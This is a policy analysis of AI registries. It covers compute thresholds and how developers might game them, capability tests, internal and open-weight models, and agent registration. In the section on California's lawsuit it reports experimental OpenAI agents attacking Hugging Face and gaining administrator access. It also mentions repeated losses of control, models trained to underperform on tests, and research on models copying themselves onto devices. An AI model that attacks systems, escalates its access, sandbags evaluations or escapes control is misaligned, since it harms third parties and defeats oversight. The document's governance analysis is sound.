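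A DHS directive that took effect in September now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including a ban on improper mass surveillance, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. A critic quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) objected that waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiry date. OMB separately requires agencies to report waivers for high-impact uses, so the new power matters most for uses that DHS has classed below high-impact, where the public might never learn of a waiver.

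### What other countries record

The American inventory is unusually detailed by international standards. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examines 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Only 14 of those countries had a national list that could be analysed separately, and many of the others appear only in international databases.

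Every list named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only the US had a field for appeals. Only the US and the Netherlands had one for risks, only France and the US had one for outside evaluation, and only France and the Netherlands had one for the legal basis. So in most of these countries, an official trying to enforce a right of appeal could use the list to find the system but not to learn whether an appeal existed.

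Short forms were easier to complete. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 subjects in the comparison, but agencies had filled in only 54.9 per cent of the fields on average. Argentina's list covered five subjects, and all its fields were filled in. A government could therefore raise its completion rate by removing the difficult questions.

Britain's entries were also almost complete, but there were only 133, even though Britain made its reporting standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Das and Guha compared the British list with 135 British records in a Europe-wide database and could confirm only six matches. By that count, the official list held about half of the 262 systems across the two. The true share may be higher because the researchers could have missed some matches. The two lists may also define their subject differently.

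The Dutch register is much larger, with 1,507 records, but a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Supervisory authorities and campaign groups told her that the entries were of limited use to them. But a register can improve how an agency behaves even if few outsiders read it. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks.

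Nieuwenhuizen's findings appear in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, a German study by Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026). The researchers turned a proposal for a national German register into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. MaKI, the main platform for public bodies, listed 115 active systems in May 2026, up from 46 when it opened in January 2025. Agencies take part voluntarily. The platform has fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation.

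Peljto and colleagues also found no entries from Germany's federal police or its Federal Criminal Police Office, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened the first city registers in 2020 with fairly uncontroversial systems and nothing on welfare fraud detection or predictive policing. Agencies that can choose what to list can easily leave out the systems most likely to provoke complaints.

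### Permanent numbers, old versions and reasons

Das and colleagues propose giving every use a persistent identifier, a public code that stays the same in every version of its entry. Accurint would keep its code even if the Justice Department renamed it or moved it to another bureau. If the department split a use in two, each new entry would link back to the original. Researchers could then follow all the uses from year to year, instead of the 62 per cent they managed to match.

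The inventory should also keep old versions and record changes to its questions. Readers could then see that Veterans Affairs once described the data behind its patient score, and that OMB, not the Justice Department, removed the question about whether Accurint can act without a person. ClinicalTrials.gov already provides permanent numbers and old versions for drug trials, so neither is technically ambitious. In Germany, Peljto and colleagues couldn't establish whether either platform keeps such a history.

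Their third proposal is that agencies give a reason for every reclassification, including direct moves to the lowest class. In the entry, the agency would record the old and new classes, the responsible office, the evidence that office considered, and whether the system, the official criteria or only the agency's description had changed. The department would have to choose between those explanations for Accurint, and an auditor could check its choice against the identical descriptions of the tool's outputs.

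Das and colleagues would also use separate labels for a late answer, a question that no longer applies and an answer withheld by law. With those labels, the 94 blanks from Veterans Affairs would have looked like overdue work rather than a refusal to consider the risks, and OMB could have sent the department a list of the answers still due.

These changes would take agencies some time, particularly if they had to write a separate reason for each of thousands of uses. OMB could limit the work by requiring a full explanation only when a use enters or leaves the strictest class. Among the matched uses, agencies would have had to explain 44 exits and a smaller number of entries. The Justice Department could still paste the same sentence into all of its forms, so someone outside the department would need the authority to send them back.

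## Do thresholds invite developers to stay below them?

US agencies could move a tool out of the strictest class because the class depended on an official's judgement. A threshold based on training compute leaves less room for that, since a developer either used more than 10^26 operations to train a model or didn't. But a fixed number can fail in other ways. A developer can plan or describe a training run so that it falls just below the number, which is called threshold gaming. In threshold drift, better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so the number no longer identifies the models that lawmakers had in mind. Drift can happen without bad faith, and fixing it requires different changes to the law than fixing gaming does.

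### Why laws count operations

A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model before training starts, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. About two of the six operations go toward making a prediction and about four toward working out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those active parameters count.

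Take a model with 10^12 active parameters and 1.6 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with about 9.6 × 10^25 operations would be just under the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and at nearly ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission about it, but none of the three state laws would cover it unless the training data grew by about 4 per cent.

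An official can also estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer achieves 40 per cent of that. With 25,000 chips, the run would take about 111 days. If the developer had rented the chips for 200 days, an official would have good reason to ask how it used them for the other 89. The registry form that McKernon and colleagues proposed asks for the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the developer's total computing capacity, so an official could compare the figures within a single entry.

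A developer that wanted to report a false total for computing power would therefore have to falsify several other numbers, and its cloud company's invoices might contradict them. California's failed Senate Bill 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A law like that gives officials a second set of records. Faking a low score on a capability test could be much easier, because a developer can train a model to do badly on it.

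Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at the governor's request before SB 53 passed. The report favoured compute among the measures based on cost but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures.

### Sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency, or how much developers can do with the same compute, improves about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about threefold. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old and new models. Ho and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to put many tests and models on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

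| Time since a capability first needed 10^26 operations | Compute needed, at sixfold a year | Compute needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would also fall below the European threshold in about 15 months at the faster rate, or a little over two years at the slower rate.

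The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A gain that a leading laboratory measures on its biggest runs may therefore be much smaller for a company working at a hundredth of the scale. The estimates are also averages, and a single breakthrough could reduce the compute needed by much more in a few months.

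Even so, the Department of Technology's yearly review of California's definitions is poorly suited to sixfold yearly progress. In the 15 months between the signing of SB 53 and the first recommendations, progress at that rate would cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25. The Legislature would then have to pass a new law, while the compute needed kept falling. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, also limits what the department can recommend by directing it to align with a federal definition if there is one.

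### Anthropic's models under the line

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers are already staying below compute thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

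The figure includes training done after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public clues, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did pass 10^26. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model.

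Under SB 53, staying below the threshold matters most for duties that attach to a particular model, such as the transparency report. A model below the threshold isn't legally a frontier model, however capable it is, so Anthropic could legally release it without a report. The company would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained at least one model above the threshold and had enough revenue. A rival with the same revenue that had trained only models using 8 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, even if its models were just as capable.

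New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their new lists of companies would miss that rival too. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would also miss it, unless the model passed one of their other thresholds, such as the amount of training data. The hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered would be harder for established laboratories to avoid, because one large model would bring all of a company's frontier work under the law.

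None of this is evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Compute is expensive, so a developer that can get the same model from fewer operations has reason to use fewer, with or without SB 53. A company aiming to stay exempt would not need to go far below the threshold, yet backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". *AI Can Get Stronger Without Piling On Chips* (2026), a news report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, says that in June 2026 the company recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level. That would bring many of its own models back under the rules.

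Anthropic may have commercial reasons to want a lower threshold, since rules that a large laboratory can easily afford may hurt its smaller rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes this argument against a bill that Anthropic is said to have drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which Sacks predicted that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that this was about 100 times below the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at roughly 10^27.

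Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the second point, because the gap is under tenfold for a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The first point is stronger. On the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and computing keeps getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the hardware performance available for the same money improves by about 1.3 times a year.

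Over time, a compute threshold therefore misses some highly capable models, because developers need fewer operations to train them, and covers some ordinary models, because more companies can afford a large training run. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models but also more of the ordinary ones. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting those with low revenue from most duties, as SB 53 does, but a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt too.

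### Five arguments about the total

A developer close to the threshold may be able to get below it by changing how its training compute is counted, without changing its model. The figures in this table are invented, but each dispute could arise under any law that bases its threshold on training compute.

| What the developer did | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, then used 8 × 10^24 more to improve its reasoning | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
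| Had a model with 10^12 parameters write 10^13 tokens of data for a run of 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.16 × 10^26 |
| Trained a small model with 6 × 10^25 operations on the answers of a large one that had taken 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Made two versions of a base model that had taken 4 × 10^25, spent 2 × 10^25 on each, and merged them | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Obtained a model that had taken another company 7 × 10^25 and trained it further with 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

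California has mostly settled the simplest case, later training. SB 53 adds the operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to those used in the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Generating the attempts may take more operations than adjusting the model's parameters, and a developer could argue that only the adjustments count as training.

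This rule could also affect Anthropic's figure. Nesov thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a new model by continuing to train an old one. If so, the old model's operations would count towards the new model's total in California. A company that reported only the additional training could honestly give a number below 10^26 for a model whose total under California's rule is above that threshold. No public information shows whether Anthropic counted this way.

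Generating synthetic data, which is text or other training material produced by a model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The European Union's AI Act mentions synthetic data, along with fine-tuning, in a recital on cumulative compute, so EU officials would have a good argument for including this compute in a model's total. Orrick's summary of the Californian rule doesn't mention it. If a developer generated the data once and used it for five models, officials would have to decide whether to count all the compute toward every model, divide it by five, or assign it all to the first.

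Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, can give the small model much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. If one company trained both, it has already crossed the compute threshold with the large model, but it might release only the small one and argue that it owes no transparency report. If the large model belongs to someone else, the company that trained the small one may have no model above the threshold. Counting the large model's full compute toward the small one every time would be too harsh, because a student's homework helper trained on a few thousand of the large model's answers would then count as a frontier model.

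To merge two models, a developer combines their parameters, often by averaging them, which takes almost no compute. The dispute in the table is whether to count the compute used to train their shared base model once or twice. Counting it once matches the compute actually used and would probably be the fairer rule.

In the last case, California's rule points to the higher count, but the second company may not know the first company's total. The revenue threshold combines affiliates' revenue, so a parent company can't avoid it by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The rule probably doesn't cover two independent companies that split the training and share the benefits by contract.

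SB 53 stops developers from escaping its rules by cutting a training run short. Its definition of a frontier developer, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out, also covers a company that has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A developer that starts a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered even if it stops at 9.9 × 10^25, but developers are still free to plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25 from the outset.

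### Is anyone clustering below the line?

There is no published evidence that AI developers are keeping their models just below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If they were, a chart of models by training compute would show an unusually large number slightly below a threshold and a gap slightly above it. If developers were using less compute only because training had become more efficient, the models would be spread more evenly over the range below.

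Researchers couldn't draw a reliable version of that chart today. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that public estimates for Claude have been too high. If an estimate of 2 × 10^26 is three times too large, the true figure is about 7 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Few companies train models of this size, so three models just under the threshold could easily be a coincidence. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year. The lack of evidence that developers deliberately stay below the threshold is therefore weak reassurance that they don't.

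A registry could provide better data. McKernon and colleagues would ask developers to report compute within 10 per cent, which is accurate enough to show a cluster of models near a threshold but not always to determine whether a particular model crossed it. If a developer reported 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26. Officials would want a more exact figure from any developer near the threshold. They would also need entries for models below it, because a registry that starts at 10^26 can't show how many models were trained with 9.9 × 10^25.

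Economists have measured clustering below thresholds in other fields. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, including duties to set up worker representation and to draw up a plan before large redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French companies between 1995 and 2007 for *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found a cluster of companies just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of companies at 50. They estimated that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

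Some of those companies may have had more employees than they admitted. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared companies' own statements of their size with payroll records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the clustering just below the threshold. The French case therefore includes both kinds of gaming, since some companies may really have stayed small while others reported fewer employees than they had. Officials could tell the two apart because they had payroll records as well as the companies' own statements.

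Spain offers a closer parallel, because crossing its revenue threshold brings more scrutiny but no new duties. A special tax unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in *Under the Radar* (2018) that companies clustered just below that figure. The effect was strongest in industries where sales leave a good paper trail, which is where extra inspectors could find the most. Companies therefore seem to respond to the chance of inspection itself.

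The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, adds duties at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. At 10 tonnes, for example, a company must normally prepare a chemical safety report. The regulation counts each legal entity separately, so a group could import nine tonnes of a substance through each of two subsidiaries and stay in the lower band. Companies clearly have an incentive to stay below a threshold, but outsiders can't easily measure its effect because the public register gives tonnages only as bands, which don't distinguish 2 tonnes from 9.9.

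AI developers would give up even less by staying below a threshold than a French employer would. The developer in the first example could have crossed 10^26 with 4 per cent more data, and a model trained without that extra data would be only very slightly worse. A small company loses more by not hiring a 50th employee. Newcomers about to train their first model near the threshold probably have the strongest motive to stay below it, since they would avoid the whole law. A laboratory that has already crossed it would avoid only the paperwork for one more model.

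### Other places to draw the line

Lawmakers could use something other than compute, but each of the alternatives can fail too.

| Measure | How a developer could stay outside | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Dispute what counts, or stop slightly short | Officials with training logs; cloud companies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Make the model do badly on the test, or test it without useful tools | Expert evaluators with full access |
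| Pretraining loss | Rely more on later training, which the measure ignores | Evaluators with the model and a common set of texts |
| Revenue | Delay sales, or earn the money in a company it doesn't control | Tax authorities and accountants |
| Research spending | Call the spending something else | Auditors; outsiders only if the company publishes accounts |
| Number of users | Dispute who counts, or sell through other companies' products | The company, from its own records; officials on request |
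| Official designation | Keep the model secret, or challenge the decision in court | The officials themselves, once they know of the model |

A capability threshold would be closest to what lawmakers care about, and it wouldn't become outdated as training became more efficient. Leading companies already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. Every policy that the evaluation group METR studied in 2024 had them, for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and 12 companies had published policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

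But a capability threshold depends on accurate tests. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. Also, nobody can test a model until it exists, whereas a developer can calculate compute from its plans. If the law required registration only after a model had shown a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid registering by not testing for one.

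Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to show officials or the public why it reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR also reported that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. If a regulator relied on such a judgement to decide that a law applied to a company, it would have to defend the judgement in court, where an operation count would be far easier to explain.

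Pretraining loss is a newer candidate for a threshold. It measures how well a model predicts text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Because loss is measured before reinforcement learning, two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do if one has had much more reinforcement learning.

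Revenue is appealing as a measure because it is easy to audit, but it follows a model's success and has little to do with the danger at the time of training. The Spanish case also shows that companies will adjust the revenue they report. Research spending comes earlier and is harder to hide in a large company. But a fixed spending threshold would also become outdated, because algorithms and hardware are both getting cheaper to use. If the threefold and 1.3-fold estimates are right, the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year. The threshold would still cover the biggest laboratories, which keep spending more, but it would miss imitators that spend less.

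The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with an audience, such as wrong medical advice, but it is useless for a model that its developer keeps internal. Companies also argue about who counts as a user. The EU applies extra rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. The fashion retailer Zalando had reported more than 83 million, but argued that only people who saw goods from outside sellers should count, which would have put it below the threshold. An EU court rejected the argument in September 2025.

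Letting officials designate individual models is the best way to cover models that nobody foresaw. The European Commission can already place a general-purpose model in the strictest category even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, so a developer gains less by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24. But the Commission can use this power only on models it has heard of, and the power lets officials choose their targets.

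A threshold is harder to game if it combines several criteria. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six: a company's valuation, the capital it has raised for AI, its research spending, its AI revenue, its training compute and the number of its AI staff. It has a separate requirement about capability. If exceeding the threshold for any one of the six were enough to bring a company under the rules, a company would have to keep all six low to avoid them, and few could do that and still compete at the frontier. But the rules would also cover more harmless companies, perhaps because investors had valued them generously.

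California's government now wants some duties that don't depend on a threshold. In November 2026 its advisers recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company couldn't avoid these standards by staying below a threshold, because they would cover everyone. But inspectors can't visit every company that trains a model, and whatever criterion they use to decide which to visit first will work as a threshold in practice.

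Separating the duty to register from the heavier duties would help. The French threshold encourages clustering partly because so many obligations begin at the same headcount. If a developer at 10^25 operations only had to submit a short confidential entry, it would gain little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, and the cost to the start-ups Sacks worries about would be small. Officials could then use capability tests, or designation, to decide which registered models needed audits and safety reports. The registration threshold would still go out of date, and someone would need the power to lower it without a new statute.

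## Which AI systems stay unregistered?

A lower compute threshold would bring more models into a registry, but many systems stay unregistered whatever their size. Some are used only inside the company that made them. Others circulate as free downloads, come from abroad, or belong to armies and research groups that the law exempts. AI agents are also hard to register because it isn't obvious what should get an entry. Other laws still apply to most of these systems, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

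### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California and New York define "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party. A developer therefore owes no transparency report on a model that only its own staff use.

This gap matters less if the model is released soon afterwards, because the public still gets the report, though late. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, a figure that Pistillo cites in an updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

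Some models may now stay internal permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to control them in tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If either company never released a model, the transparency report for it would never be due.

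Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs. Staff can keep retraining such a model without giving it a new version number, so even if a registry covered internal use, it would be hard to tell when a new entry was due.

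The state laws cover some internal use. Besides confidential risk summaries from large developers, California requires incident reports to specify whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" internally, but neither California nor New York defines that term.

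The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, shows how hard it is to close the gap with a power to demand information. Officials could have asked a developer for its code, training data and parameters, but they would first have needed to know that the developer had a model large enough for the law to apply, and they lack that information when the model is internal.

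It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to an AI system that a provider puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo finds the most persuasive argument for coverage in a recital, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A laboratory that connects a model to its code and computing cluster has arguably done both.

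However, the same recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a laboratory's internal model writes the training code for its next public model, the laboratory could call this an internal process, and the Commission could reply that the next product depends on it. The Commission has the better argument, but Pistillo regards the wider question as open. Kwon and Casper note that even if the Act does apply, officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market.

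### California's case over unreleased models

California has already used general law to sue over unreleased models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on whether a company has released a model.

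OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

According to the state's account of its investigation, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. The California Attorney General also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. With a registry of models under test, officials could have seen which models to ask about, and numbered incident reports would have made gaps easier to find, although a registry would not have stopped the attack.

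The case also depended on an outside victim. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In another incident in the complaint, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, where no outsider could have noticed. The state can accuse OpenAI of deception partly because the company had assured the public that its tests were secure. A laboratory that had made no such assurance would be harder to sue for deception, though it could still face a nuisance claim.

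### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Registering the original is simple because the developer usually publishes it under its own name. Copies are harder to track. If someone downloads a registered model, strips out its safety training and posts the result under a new name, the original registry entry doesn't describe the modified version.

Officials can't apply a recall rule to downloaded copies of a model, because the developer can delete the files from its own page but not from other people's computers. Hadfield's off-switch works best when a customer's software calls the developer's server, but a company running a downloaded copy doesn't call that server. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check the model's registration. She thought open models fell short of the frontier because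 they were considerably smaller than GPT-4, but developers have since released open models well beyond GPT-4.

Cloud companies' records don't cover copies that people run on their own hardware, and hardware that can run them is getting more common. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a study of whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the study listed vehicles, drones and walking robots among the devices whose chips could run such a model. A registry of models wouldn't show where the copies on those devices were.

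The law can still apply to whoever uses a copy of an open-weight model. For example, sending fraudulent emails is a crime whichever model wrote them. If the fictional Harbour Software builds a CV-sorting tool on a downloaded model and sells it in the EU, Harbour is the tool's provider and will have to register it. A registry of systems can therefore cover some uses of open-weight models that a registry of models would not, but it can't cover private use by someone who sells nothing.

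### Services from abroad

Suppose a company with no European office sells a CV-sorting service over the internet. The AI Act applies to foreign providers if people in the EU use the system's output, as Pistillo explains, so the company may well have to register. But an official in Estonia can't easily inspect the company or collect a fine from it. Officials also have to find such a service before they can block its website or order app stores to drop it, as China does with unfiled services.

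Hadfield's penalties for commercial buyers would help here, because regulators could penalize an Estonian bank that bought the unregistered service. They would do little about a person at home who uses a foreign chatbot for medical advice.

Ordinary liability law also works best against the local business. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A customer could bring a claim like Moffatt's against a local company that uses a foreign chatbot. The person at home may have similar rights against the foreign provider, but would probably have to enforce them in another country.

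### Military, security and research uses

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US inventory rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An official enforcing those rules can't require anyone to register a targeting system or publish an assessment of its risks. If a supplier sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the exemption covers only the army's use.

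International humanitarian law still binds the army. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States must review the legality of a new weapon before using it. This review is the nearest equivalent to registration before launch, but each state conducts its own and need not publish it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a state should repeat the review if an update changes how the weapon behaves, because the earlier review did not cover the new behavior.

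Some armed forces keep records that could serve as an internal registry. Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each function that uses AI, and staff must document every transfer of that responsibility. These records would help a military investigator trace a decision, but outsiders couldn't use them to count the systems. US policy requires designs that allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 required the Pentagon to update that policy within 90 days, but by November there was no public sign of an update.

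The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should cover, for example, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not one that speeds up a company's product development. This distinction is sensible, though hard to enforce, because the same staff could use one model for both purposes. But calling a project research doesn't remove liability for damage. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for instance, is about models that the company was testing.

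### Tools that organisations build for themselves

If AI systems have to be registered only when they are sold, the registry will omit tools that companies build for their own use. Suppose a supermarket chain's own programmers build a tool to sort CVs. If the law requires only vendors to register and test such tools, the supermarket doesn't have to do either. Discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant may not know that the tool exists.

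The EU has largely closed this gap on paper, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the supermarket will count as a provider and will have to register its tool. It wouldn't have to register a tool it had bought.

Employers can't register tools they don't know about. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which promotes a registry of its own design, states that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, but it gives no figures. For example, a manager who pastes 80 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten has made a hiring tool in a few minutes. Government inventories can miss tools that officials make in the same way. The employer remains liable for discrimination, and company directors have a duty to take reasonable steps to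 find out what their company is doing.

### What counts as one agent?

Suppose Harbour also sells Restock, an agent that orders medicines for pharmacies. Restock uses models from three companies, one to plan the orders, one to read invoices and one to negotiate by email. On Monday it acts for one pharmacy, and by Friday for 40. For large orders, it starts several temporary copies of itself, which stop running an hour later. One of these copies orders ten times too much of a heart drug.

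A registry of models would have three entries, none with Harbour's or the pharmacy's name. Each model might also run inside thousands of other products, so suspending it to stop one bad ordering agent would disrupt all of them. A registry of systems would have one entry for Restock, with Harbour's name but not the pharmacy's. A registry of agents could have one entry, 40 entries, or a new entry for every temporary copy.

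*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to the people behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself. The wholesaler that wants payment for the heart drug needs only thin identity. An official needs thick identity to shut down the faulty version without stopping the other pharmacies' orders, or to find out whether an agent banned last week has returned under a new name. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity for agents, the "A-corp", with a registry, and argues that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

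### Proposals to register agents

Hadfield wants a public record that links each agent to a person or company that can receive legal papers. Her off-switch for models would also apply to agents, so a wholesaler's software would reject an order from an agent whose registration was missing or revoked. If lawmakers later let agents own property and make contracts in their own names, she would also require those agents to hold assets or insurance to pay claims.

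Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers that show when an AI agent took part in an activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes work on separate identifiers for different conversations with the same model. With these, Harbour could find the copy that ordered the heart drug, although the identifier alone wouldn't show who had to pay.

Kevin Werbach's scheme has a third tier, above basic and fuller registration, that deals with payment. The deployer posts a bond and agrees in advance to a procedure for settling disputes, so the wholesaler could recover money even if Harbour stopped answering its letters. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that these remedies come only after the agent has exceeded its authority. Its own design would check each action against recorded limits before it goes ahead, and might block any order above 500 packs. Blocking a mistaken order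 is better than refunding it, but it requires someone to foresee the mistake and set the right limit.

Volume is already a problem on voluntary registries. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 agent identity registrations and, by 1 September 2026, 505,567 pieces of feedback about the agents. Registration is cheap and needs no permission, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent has a separate operator or does anything. Officials therefore couldn't use the total number of registrations as a denominator when calculating rates.

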